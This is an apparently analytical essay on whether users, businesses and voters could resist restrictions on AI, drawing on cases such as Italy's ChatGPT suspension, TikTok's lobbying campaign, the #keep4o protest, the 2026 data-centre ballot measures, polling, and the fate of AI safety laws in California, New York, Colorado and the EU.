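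People who pay nothing for a chatbot may still value it highly. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for money. Each person was offered one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. The researchers used the share of people who refused each amount to estimate how much compensation users would need. They then multiplied the average compensation by the number of American users aged 18 to 64 to estimate consumer surplus, the benefit users get beyond what they pay.

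| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average compensation for one month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median compensation for one month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The median matters more than the average to a politician estimating how many voters would be angry. Half of users would give up every AI tool for a month for about $11, but 12 per cent refused even $500. That 12 per cent accounts for about $60 of the $124.50 average, or nearly half of the measured value. Their true share may be larger, because the researchers capped each person's loss at $500.

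By these figures, a month without any AI tools would cost American users about $14 billion. Olson would still expect most of them to do nothing, since half would each lose less than $12. The most likely protesters are the people who turned down $500. They probably include many who use AI every day at work, since frequent use was the strongest predictor of a high valuation.

The answers are hypothetical, because nobody in the survey lost access. Respondents were also asked to imagine losing every AI tool at once. They used 2.6 products on average, and neither the number of products nor the choice of product significantly affected how much compensation they wanted. If a government suspended only Claude, many users could switch to ChatGPT or Gemini the same day, and their loss would be far smaller.

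Collis and Brynjolfsson's first estimate put the consumer surplus from generative AI at $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion in American revenue, according to an article excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). The latest survey, in July 2026, raised the annual figure to $183 billion. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* attributes the growth since March to new users, because the average value per person fell slightly. The total can therefore keep rising without existing users valuing AI more.

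### Italy: a suspension that users could get round

On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking access to ChatGPT there, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Garante objected that the company had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and did not check whether users were at least 13.

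Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, took the users' side within days and called the block excessive, according to Reuters' *Italian minister says country's ban on ChatGPT is excessive* (2023). He later argued that companies and start-ups were using ChatGPT for work and that Italy would fall behind other European countries, Futurism reports. But the Garante is independent of ministers, so Salvini could not cancel the order himself. Callander recommends giving authority over AI to an independent agency for a similar reason.

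Garante privacy's *ChatGPT*, a statement of 12 April, lists the conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to this use, and ask users to confirm their age. It also had to submit a plan for proper age verification and pay for a public information campaign. ANSA (2023) reports that the company made enough changes for service to resume on 28 April. Italian users got ChatGPT back because OpenAI accepted most of the regulator's demands, and there is little sign that users' complaints forced the regulator to give way.

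The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court in Rome annulled that decision in March 2026. The court ruled that the Garante lacked jurisdiction and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026).

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied the activity of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. For two working days, the suspension halved the likelihood that programmers released finished software, but only among those who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. Broader measures of these programmers' output did not change significantly. The best-known claim about the suspension, that it halved the output of Italian programmers, comes from this study but overstates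 its finding.

Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They compared Italian programmers with those in Austria, France and Spain, using more than 36,000 GitHub accounts over the four working days before the suspension and the four after it. They found no significant change in overall output. Less experienced programmers, those who had joined GitHub since 2017, became about 8 per cent more likely to produce something on a given day, though this result is only marginally significant. Project owners also accepted a larger share of the changes these programmers proposed. Experienced programmers closed fewer reported problems, which is a fairly routine task.

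The researchers suspect that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down, although ChatGPT may just have distracted them. Either way, a sudden collapse in programming probably did not cause the lower share prices that Bertomeu and colleagues found among exposed Italian companies. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant based on OpenAI's technology, so the study cannot show what would happen if a government suspended every such tool.

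Many Italians got around the block. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day and then fell back. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, was about 9 per cent higher that week, according to Kreitmeir and Raschky's first paper.

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes between leaving an unsatisfactory situation and complaining about it. Someone who can reach ChatGPT through a VPN for a few euros a month has less reason to write to a minister, so a restriction may survive partly because it is easy to evade. ChatGPT was also only four months old in March 2023, and far fewer people relied on it for work than today.

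### Uber and TikTok: when companies mobilise their customers

Uber's early campaigns are the standard example of a platform using its customers against a regulator. In July 2015, when New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, wanted to limit the number of cars for hire, Uber added a "de Blasio" option to its app that showed passengers long waits or no cars and made it easy for them to email the city. The mayor dropped the plan that month and agreed to a traffic study instead.

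Three years later Uber had more passengers and campaigned again, but the city council approved a limit on new licences. By then traffic was worse, several professional drivers had killed themselves, and drivers' groups had made low pay a public issue. Passengers, who risked longer waits, faced organised opponents with a more serious grievance.

In London, more than 800,000 people signed a petition after the transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence in 2017. The authority did not reverse its decision, but Uber kept operating while it appealed. A court gave it a short-term licence in 2018 after the company changed how it was run.

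Uber won its biggest victory in California, where a state law that took effect in 2020 threatened to make its drivers employees, with rights such as a minimum wage and sick pay. Uber, Lyft and other app companies responded with Proposition 22, a ballot measure to exempt them. They spent about $200 million on it, roughly ten times as much as their opponents, and used their apps to message passengers and drivers. Uber and Lyft also threatened to suspend their services in the state if a court made them reclassify drivers. About 59 per cent of voters backed the measure, and California's Supreme Court upheld it in 2024.

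Proposition 22 made it easy for customers to help the companies. Customers had a specific service to lose, the companies told them which law to blame, and they only had to mark a ballot they were already filling in. Still, nobody can separate passengers' own concern about fares and waiting times from the effect of $200 million of advertising, much of which was about drivers' pay and flexible hours.

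TikTok tried a similar approach on 7 March 2024. Congress was considering a bill that would force ByteDance, the app's Chinese owner, to sell it or lose access to the American market. TikTok showed users a message saying that Congress planned a "total ban", asked for their postcode and offered to connect them to their representative. So many people called that some congressional offices turned off their phones.

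The House committee in charge of the bill approved it 50 to 0 that day, and six days later the full House passed it 352 to 65. A revised version became law in April. TikTok said it had 170 million American users, but many were too young to vote, and the bill let all of them keep the app if ByteDance sold it. Several legislators also said the calls proved their point, because a company with a Chinese owner had just used its app to influence American politics. An American AI company would not face that objection, though legislators might still resent a campaign that looked manufactured.

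Users had more influence after the law passed. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline, and TikTok went offline for less than a day, returning after Donald Trump promised not to enforce it. Once in office, he repeatedly postponed enforcement over the next year. In January 2026 ByteDance transferred the American business to a joint venture led by mostly American investors, keeping a stake of just under 20 per cent.

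Trump had said that TikTok helped him win young voters, so he may have wanted to avoid being the president who took it away. He had other reasons to keep it running, since he wanted a trade agreement with China, and Jeff Yass, a major Republican donor, had a large stake in ByteDance through his investment firm. The case suggests that users can matter more to the official who has to switch off a service than to the legislators who vote for a deadline nine months away.

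### Attachment to one model

Some people are personally attached to AI. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which most ChatGPT users had been talking to for over a year. Paying customers objected so strongly that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag #keep4o during nine days that month. In about 27 per cent, users expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and in 13 per cent they described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user mourned a "safe haven", while another complained that losing the model without notice hurt a creative business. In many posts, users also treated the choice of model as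 a right, and Lai argues that losing this choice turned private grievances into a collective protest. The study measured only how people worded their posts, so it cannot establish that the loss of choice caused this change.

The 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts. Wu (2026) later collected 61,846 original posts in several languages, written between August 2025 and March 2026, for *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. The campaign therefore lasted for months, but the number of posts is a poor guide to how many people took part.

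OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. By then only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). ChatGPT had just over 900 million weekly users, so this was probably no more than about 900,000 people. The percentage understates the model's popularity, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. If all 900,000 were individual subscribers, they made up nearly 2 per cent of the 50 million people in that group.

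OpenAI did not reverse its decision the second time. It said it had responded to the earlier complaints by making its newer models warmer and easier to customise, and it considered them a substitute. Many protesters disagreed because they did not see a model that could do the same tasks as the same companion.

A small, committed group of customers had made one of the world's most valuable companies reverse a decision in a day. They could cancel their subscriptions, an advantage they would not have against a government regulator. ChatGPT's growth slowed that autumn, partly because of the reaction to GPT-5, according to a report in The Information relayed by PYMNTS.

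The protesters also blamed OpenAI, which did not want to amplify their complaints. If a government ordered the suspension of a popular model, the same people would blame officials, and the developer could contact all of them through its app. A campaign of that kind would be more like Proposition 22 than #keep4o, and no large AI company has yet had reason to try one in a democracy.

### Why users did not stop Australia's social media ban

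Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. Companies can face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face none. Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google all argued against the law or its application to them, and Reddit challenged it in court after it took effect. Parliament had passed the law a year before it took effect, with support from both main parties. A YouGov poll at the time found 77 per cent of Australians in favour.

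Platforms removed access to about 4.7 million under-16s' accounts in Australia in the first half of December, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. EMARKETER's *70% of Australian minors still use social media* reports that platforms had removed access to another 310,000 by March. One child can have several accounts, so these totals overstate how many children left.

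A survey of children gives a better idea. The share of under-16s with a social media account fell from 52.4 per cent to 42.1 per cent by March 2026, according to eSafety. Use fell by only about five percentage points, partly because people can watch some platforms without an account, and more than eight in ten were still using social media, according to Reuters' *Most Australian teens still on social media* (2026). The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media* reports that about half of the teenagers still on the apps said nobody had checked their age.

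These results help to explain why users didn't defeat the ban. Most lost nothing, so they had little to protest about. Teenagers got around the ban by entering a false birthday, much as Italians had used VPNs. Those who lost their accounts were too young to vote, and many of the parents who could vote wanted the ban.

The companies were also badly placed to organise their young users. A message urging 14-year-olds to ring their MP would have strengthened the case against the platforms, as TikTok's campaign did in Washington. Much of the criticism since then is that the law does too little. One critic quoted by SBS called it "riddled with defects" because children were dodging it or fell outside its scope. The regulator, eSafety, has accused five platforms of failing to take reasonable steps to keep children off and has moved towards enforcement. If it forces them to introduce effective age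 checks, far more children will lose access, which will be a harder test of the ban's popularity.

Other governments acted before there was proof that the ban worked. Indonesia has introduced its own ban, according to EMARKETER, and FBC News reports that many other countries have sought restrictions. The Australian case is a useful guide to age limits on AI chatbots, where parents might support the government against the companies, but a poor guide to suspending a tool that adult voters use for work, because those voters would bear the loss themselves.

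### Businesses and public bodies

User numbers are also a poor measure of which customers matter most to an AI company. Mediasat reports that OpenAI's revenue is roughly $10 billion a quarter, well below Anthropic's, although ChatGPT has many more users than Claude. The difference comes largely from business customers. OpenAI has been pursuing them too. They provided 40 per cent of its revenue in July, and the company expected that share to reach 50 per cent by the end of the year.

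Businesses are better placed than most consumers to form a constituency, because they can measure their losses and already have lawyers and trade associations. They also have fewer ways to evade a ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their networks, so a ban that individuals can get around may cut off a company's access completely.

How strongly a business would object depends on how easily it can switch. Many of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract and could leave, but few business customers seem to change supplier. In a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, 11 per cent of teams building products with AI models had changed supplier in the past year, while 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from their existing supplier. The low figure could mean that switching is hard or that customers were satisfied, and only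 a forced switch would show which.

OpenAI lets businesses and universities keep using some older models for a limited period if their work depends on them, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. This suggests that organisations need time to switch even between models from the same company. Replacing a suspended model with a competitor's would probably take longer, because staff would have to repeat their tests and the organisation might need new security checks and contracts.

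Outages provide some evidence of how people respond when they lose access without time to plan. ChatGPT was partly unavailable for most of a working day on 10 June 2025. Users complained and tried other chatbots, but they knew the service would return, so the outage showed little about how they would respond to a long suspension. The worst recent technology failure involved ordinary software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying hospital appointments. A doctor who loses an AI note-taking tool can go back to typing, as long as the hospital still has enough staff to cover the extra time. An organisation will find it much harder to go back once it has cut the staff or discarded the systems that used to do the work.

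Public bodies don't need to campaign, because they are part of the government that decides. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Although he was in open conflict with the company, he gave its most important government users, including the Department of War, six months to phase it out. Under a wider suspension, every department that relied on the model would have the same difficulty replacing it. The easiest solution would be to exempt the government's own use, but ministers would then have to explain to hospitals and businesses why those users were not exempt too.

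## Polls and ballots: what voters want and how much they care

Majorities of voters have favoured almost every AI restriction that pollsters have described to them, including, in 2025, a ban on AI more capable than humans. But far fewer voters choose a candidate because of AI, and pollsters have seldom asked what voters would give up to get these restrictions.

### Tests, a slowdown and a halt

In January 2025 the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict AI laws. Of these, 87 per cent would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release, and 60 per cent would back a ban on developing AI smarter than humans.

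In a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025, 80 per cent said the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Only 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that had little reason to want this result, because Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, founded it to help the United States compete with China.

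The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults that autumn. About 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The figure combines these two answers, so it is a better guide to support for a temporary halt than for the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar propose.

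More pollsters have asked about limits on data centres than about any other restriction on AI. Gallup found in 2026 that seven in ten Americans opposed AI data centres in their area, according to OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey in which 65 per cent of respondents and 52 per cent of Republicans opposed local construction. Ohio Northern University asked about legal limits as well as local construction, and 57 per cent of Ohio adults supported restrictions and caps on the power used by the largest sites, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

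| Restriction | Question in short | People asked | Pollster | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developers must prove systems safe before release | 2,344 British adults, January 2025 | YouGov | 87% |
| Slowdown | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 3,128 US adults, April–May 2025 | Gallup | 80% |
| Halt | No superhuman AI until proven safe, or ever | 2,000 US adults, autumn 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 64% |
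| Halt | Outlaw AI smarter than humans | 2,344 British adults, January 2025 | YouGov | 60% |
| Data-centre limits | Oppose construction in own community | 1,000 US adults, August 2026 | Talking Points Memo | 65% |
| Data-centre limits | Legal restrictions and power caps | Ohio adults, published October 2026 | Ohio Northern University | 57% |

The questions, countries and dates differ, so we can't conclude from the table that people prefer testing to a slowdown by exactly seven points. But YouGov asked the same people two of the questions, and support for the heavier restriction was 27 points lower.

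Opinion of AI in general has also been negative. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March 2026, 57 per cent said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34 per cent said the opposite, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026). In September, 70 per cent of more than 7,000 adults told NBC that they were more worried than excited about AI, according to KYMA's *NBC News poll reveals Americans' feelings toward AI and data centers* (2026). Because NBC asked different questions, the two figures don't show that opinion worsened in between. Americans' concern about AI's environmental effects did grow over the year to September, according to an AP-NORC poll covered in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

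Voters who want AI regulated do not necessarily trust the government or either party to do it. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), a January poll of 1,005 registered voters, found that six in ten thought AI use was moving too fast, but 63 per cent had little or no confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate it. When NBC asked which party handled AI better, 20 per cent chose the Republicans and 19 per cent the Democrats. Most of the others said that neither did a good job or that both were about the same.

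Outside the United States, support for regulation is broad, but worry about AI varies widely between countries. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, and 70 per cent thought AI regulation was necessary. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, found that 72 per cent of UK residents would be more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, up from 62 per cent two years earlier. In a 25-country survey by the Pew Research Center in spring 2025, about half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 16 per cent of South Koreans were. The South Korean government may therefore have less to gain from restricting AI than the Italian government.

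### How much it counted in November 2026

Two-thirds of American voters in NBC's exit poll expected AI to harm society more than help it, NDTV Profit reports. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23 per cent in the same poll called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. American television networks have usually shared exit-poll interviews, so the CBS figure may not be independent confirmation.

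A few weeks earlier, in October, only 3 per cent of voters had told NBC that AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country. The two results are compatible because NBC's respondents had to pick one issue, whereas the exit poll asked about data centres directly, and it is easy to agree that something matters when a pollster brings it up. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) adds that people object to data centres mainly because of electricity prices, and that the cost of living was the most common answer in October. Some voters who gave that answer may have had data centres in mind.

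Reason also cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Its explanation is that Republicans had turned against data centres too, so the subject no longer distinguished the candidates. Democrats may also have used these advertisements more in states and districts that were hard to win, in which case the comparison would be weak evidence of whether the message worked.

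The August survey offers some evidence that the issue helped Democrats. Among people who opposed local data centres, 48 per cent planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25 per cent for the Republican. Opposition was still linked to Democratic voting after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic differences. But people often adopt the opinions of a candidate they already favour, so support for Democrats may partly explain the opposition to data centres.

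Republican voters provide a stricter test, because many of them disagreed with President Trump about data centres. CBS News reports that most self-identified Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. For these voters, the issue rarely outweighed party loyalty. It could still decide a close race, because a candidate who would otherwise lose by 2 points would win if slightly more than one in a hundred voters switched to them from the opponent.

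### The local ballot measures

All results from the 3 November votes on data centres are now in. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and favoured limits in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). CBS News published an earlier count of at least 44 of 47 on 6 November, when a few results were still pending.

Trackers disagree about the total partly because they include different votes. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) reports that the elections website Ballotpedia counted measures from all of 2026, and that 46 out of 47 had gone in favour of limits by 4 November. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that another tracker included 13 measures that would have permitted data centres, so opponents won when those measures failed. Boulder City, Nevada, had a question of this kind, on whether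 to allow data centres in part of the Eldorado Valley.

The measures ranged from a short delay to a permanent ban. Voters in Urbana and Hubbard, Ohio, banned data centres outright, with 76 and 77 per cent in favour, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. A measure in Kansas bans "high-impact" data centres, those that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, for ten years, and only another public vote can reverse it. A measure in Maine imposes a 180-day moratorium.

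Most places chose something milder than a ban. The most common approach, especially in the Midwest, was to cap a site's power demand at about 25 megawatts, which allows a conventional data centre but keeps out the very large ones that AI companies want. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) says in its headline that all ten states voted to ban data centres, but its article counts bans in at least six localities.

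The measure that failed was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. It would have required the local government to hold public hearings before approving large industrial projects such as 100-megawatt data centres. Voters rejected only the hearing requirement, so the result does not show that they wanted a data centre.

These votes came from places where opponents were already organised. Citizens, rather than officials, started more than half of the measures, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). A proposed statewide ban in Ohio on data centres above 25 megawatts needed 413,487 signatures by 1 July, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, and did not qualify for the November ballot. Forty local victories therefore don't prove that a whole state would vote the same way, although the polls suggest many states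 would.

### A vote about water, bills and land

Residents of Hubbard can vote to ban data centres without losing access to ChatGPT. Bans elsewhere have had few consequences for voters either. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 300 local bans across the country have delayed only three projects, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts.

Most people who object to data centres give local or environmental reasons. In research published in Talking Points Memo, opponents explained their objections in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28 per cent of responses, quality of life in 15 per cent and utility costs in 10 per cent. Only 13 per cent expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry.

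Earlier in 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved a measure by 66 to 34 per cent that requires a public vote before the city creates certain large tax incremental districts. In these areas, the extra property tax from new buildings repays the cost of developing them. The measure does not concern AI, and a voter could support it simply to stop the city from subsidising developers.

But many people who oppose data centres near their homes also oppose them elsewhere. An October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos found that about two-thirds of Americans oppose new data centres anywhere in the country, and more oppose them in their own communities, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin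 that data centres represent voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI. He has an interest in that interpretation, but CBS News also found that views about data centres were linked to views about AI.

The same resident could therefore want both kinds of restriction, for different reasons. Cheaper electricity and a quieter cooling system might remove their objection to a data centre without making them more willing to accept an untested AI model. A politician would be guessing to treat the November votes as a mandate to halt AI training, or to assume that free electricity would end the argument.

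### When the restriction has a price

People can agree with a policy in a poll without giving anything up. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 97 per cent of Americans agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. When the question mentioned slower development, 80 per cent still chose rules. Some of the 17-point difference comes from people who were unsure how to answer the second question, and the two questions also differed in other ways, so the difference is a rough indication of how much support a mild, unspecified drawback might remove.

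People may be unwilling to pay for a policy even when the cost is small. AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy institute have asked Americans whether they would pay a monthly fee on their energy bill to combat climate change. Only 38 per cent were willing to pay even $1 in 2023, down from 52 per cent in 2021. Some may care about the climate but doubt that the fee would work or object to any new tax. Supporters of AI restrictions could meet the same reluctance if the restrictions made subscriptions more expensive.

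*Consumers Are Willing to Pay a Price for Explainable, but Not for Green AI* (2022) reports a more direct test of whether people will accept higher prices for AI services. Pascal König and two colleagues asked more than 1,000 people in Germany to choose between AI assistants with different prices and features. Participants would pay more for an assistant that explained itself, but not for one that used less energy. The study predates ChatGPT. Participants were also choosing a product for themselves, and might have reacted differently to a law that raised the price for everyone.

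Researchers usually use survey experiments to measure how a law's drawbacks affect support for it. They describe the same restriction to everyone, mention a drawback to a randomly chosen half, and compare the answers. Such experiments on AI restrictions are hard to find, so there is no reliable figure for how far support would shift if people heard about lost growth or a Chinese lead in AI. None appears to test the effect of mentioning pension losses.

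Researchers could ask 2,000 people whether they support a one-year halt to AI training, after telling half of them that it would cut the average retirement account by 10 per cent. A sample of that size would usually be enough to detect a shift of about six percentage points. Even a larger shift might not change the majority view. If support started at the 64 per cent found in the Future of Life Institute's survey, it would have to fall by more than 14 points to drop below half.

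Falling behind China is the drawback of restricting AI that American politicians mention most. In Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, an April 2026 poll, international competitiveness was the only subject on which more voters thought AI helped (38 per cent) than hurt (32 per cent). That does not show that they would accept weaker safety rules to stay ahead. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology companies, told Miller and colleagues after the midterms that "'beat China' did not resonate at all" where her party needed it to. She is one strategist describing a campaign that failed for many reasons, but her opinion is notable because her clients would benefit if the argument worked.

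### Users and shareholders

Using AI does not stop people from worrying about it. In NBC's poll of early 2026, 56 per cent of voters had used AI in the previous two months and 57 per cent thought its risks outweighed its benefits. At least 13 per cent of voters must therefore be in both groups, which is 23 per cent of recent users. The true share is probably much higher, because this minimum assumes that every non-user thought the risks were greater.

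Younger Americans are more likely to say AI has helped them, but also more likely to think it is bad for society. In the January Fox poll, 45 per cent of voters under 30 said AI had helped them, compared with 26 per cent of all voters, and 28 per cent said it had harmed them, compared with 20 per cent. In the October ABC poll, 65 per cent of Americans under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over. But age is only a rough guide to how much people use AI, and these comparisons do not show whether young people who use it every day are more favourable than those who never do.

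The evidence about shareholders is weaker still, because no major poll appears to compare their support for AI restrictions with other people's. Income is a rough proxy, since richer households own far more shares. In the April Fox poll, 54 per cent of voters with household incomes of at least $100,000 viewed AI favourably, compared with 43 per cent of all voters. But richer people may also like AI because it helps them at work or because they feel less threatened by it, and people who like AI can still want developers to test it. Pollsters could separate these explanations by adding a question about share ownership to a survey that already asks about restrictions.

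## AI rules proposed, passed and weakened since 2024

Most people in the polls wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. In August 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that went part of the way towards this, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California and New York have since passed weaker rules on the same subject. Governments have also stopped some AI activities, mostly for a limited time.

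### California's two bills

Scott Wiener, then a state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut a model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. Fines for a violation that caused harm could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 per cent for any later violation.

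OpenAI, Google, Meta and many technology investors opposed the bill. OpenAI warned that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. In August, legislators dropped a proposed regulator and criminal penalties for perjury, and limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had asked for many of these changes, and afterwards said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

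Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. He also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

A year later, in September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not forbid the release of any model. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a requirement for outside audits. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about 0.02 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while technology trade groups opposed it.

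Newsom objected that SB 1047 missed small models, but he signed SB 53, which misses them too. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and applies its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. He could argue that a size threshold matters less in a law that mainly requires companies to disclose information. But SB 53 also costs the companies much less, which may have influenced his decision more.

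### New York and Colorado

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology trade groups and investors opposed it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul said the two states would now share a common standard. In WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026), reporter Jon Campbell says she "kind of weakened it a bit". The act is still stricter than California's on incident reporting, giving developers 72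 hours instead of 15 days to report a serious incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and to assess the effects of these systems. After complaints from technology companies, legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department then challenged it in court. On 14 May, before the act took effect or any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removed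 "many important safety and testing requirements".

### Europe's postponement

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but most of its duties start later. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. Providers have to manage risks, check their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system priced at about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or roughly 5 to 9 per cent of the price in total.

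In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the duties by two years. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed one as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. It explained that the technical standards companies would use to comply were late and that some member states had not yet appointed enforcement authorities. Many civil society groups objected that the package would weaken people's rights.

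The AI part of the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to begin. It delayed most of these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, by 12 months, to 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Omnibus also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

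The standards were late, so the Commission had a reason besides business pressure to postpone the duties. But the companies also gained another year or more to ask for further changes.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

American companies have also tried to escape state rules through federal preemption. The first major attempt was a ten-year limit on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. Supporters wanted to spare developers from dozens of different rules. Opponents from both parties objected that Congress would block state protections without replacing them.

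President Trump tried again to curb state AI laws, this time without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The president's AI adviser, David Sacks, promised to leave state laws on children's online safety alone.

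The task force existed by January, but other parts of the plan, including the Commerce Department's review of state laws, had stalled by May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a statement that federal rules could override conflicting laws such as Colorado's. EPIC argued that the commission had no such power. Colorado had already replaced its law, so the threat of a court case may have had more effect than any ruling.

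In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and set conditions for their own purchases. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

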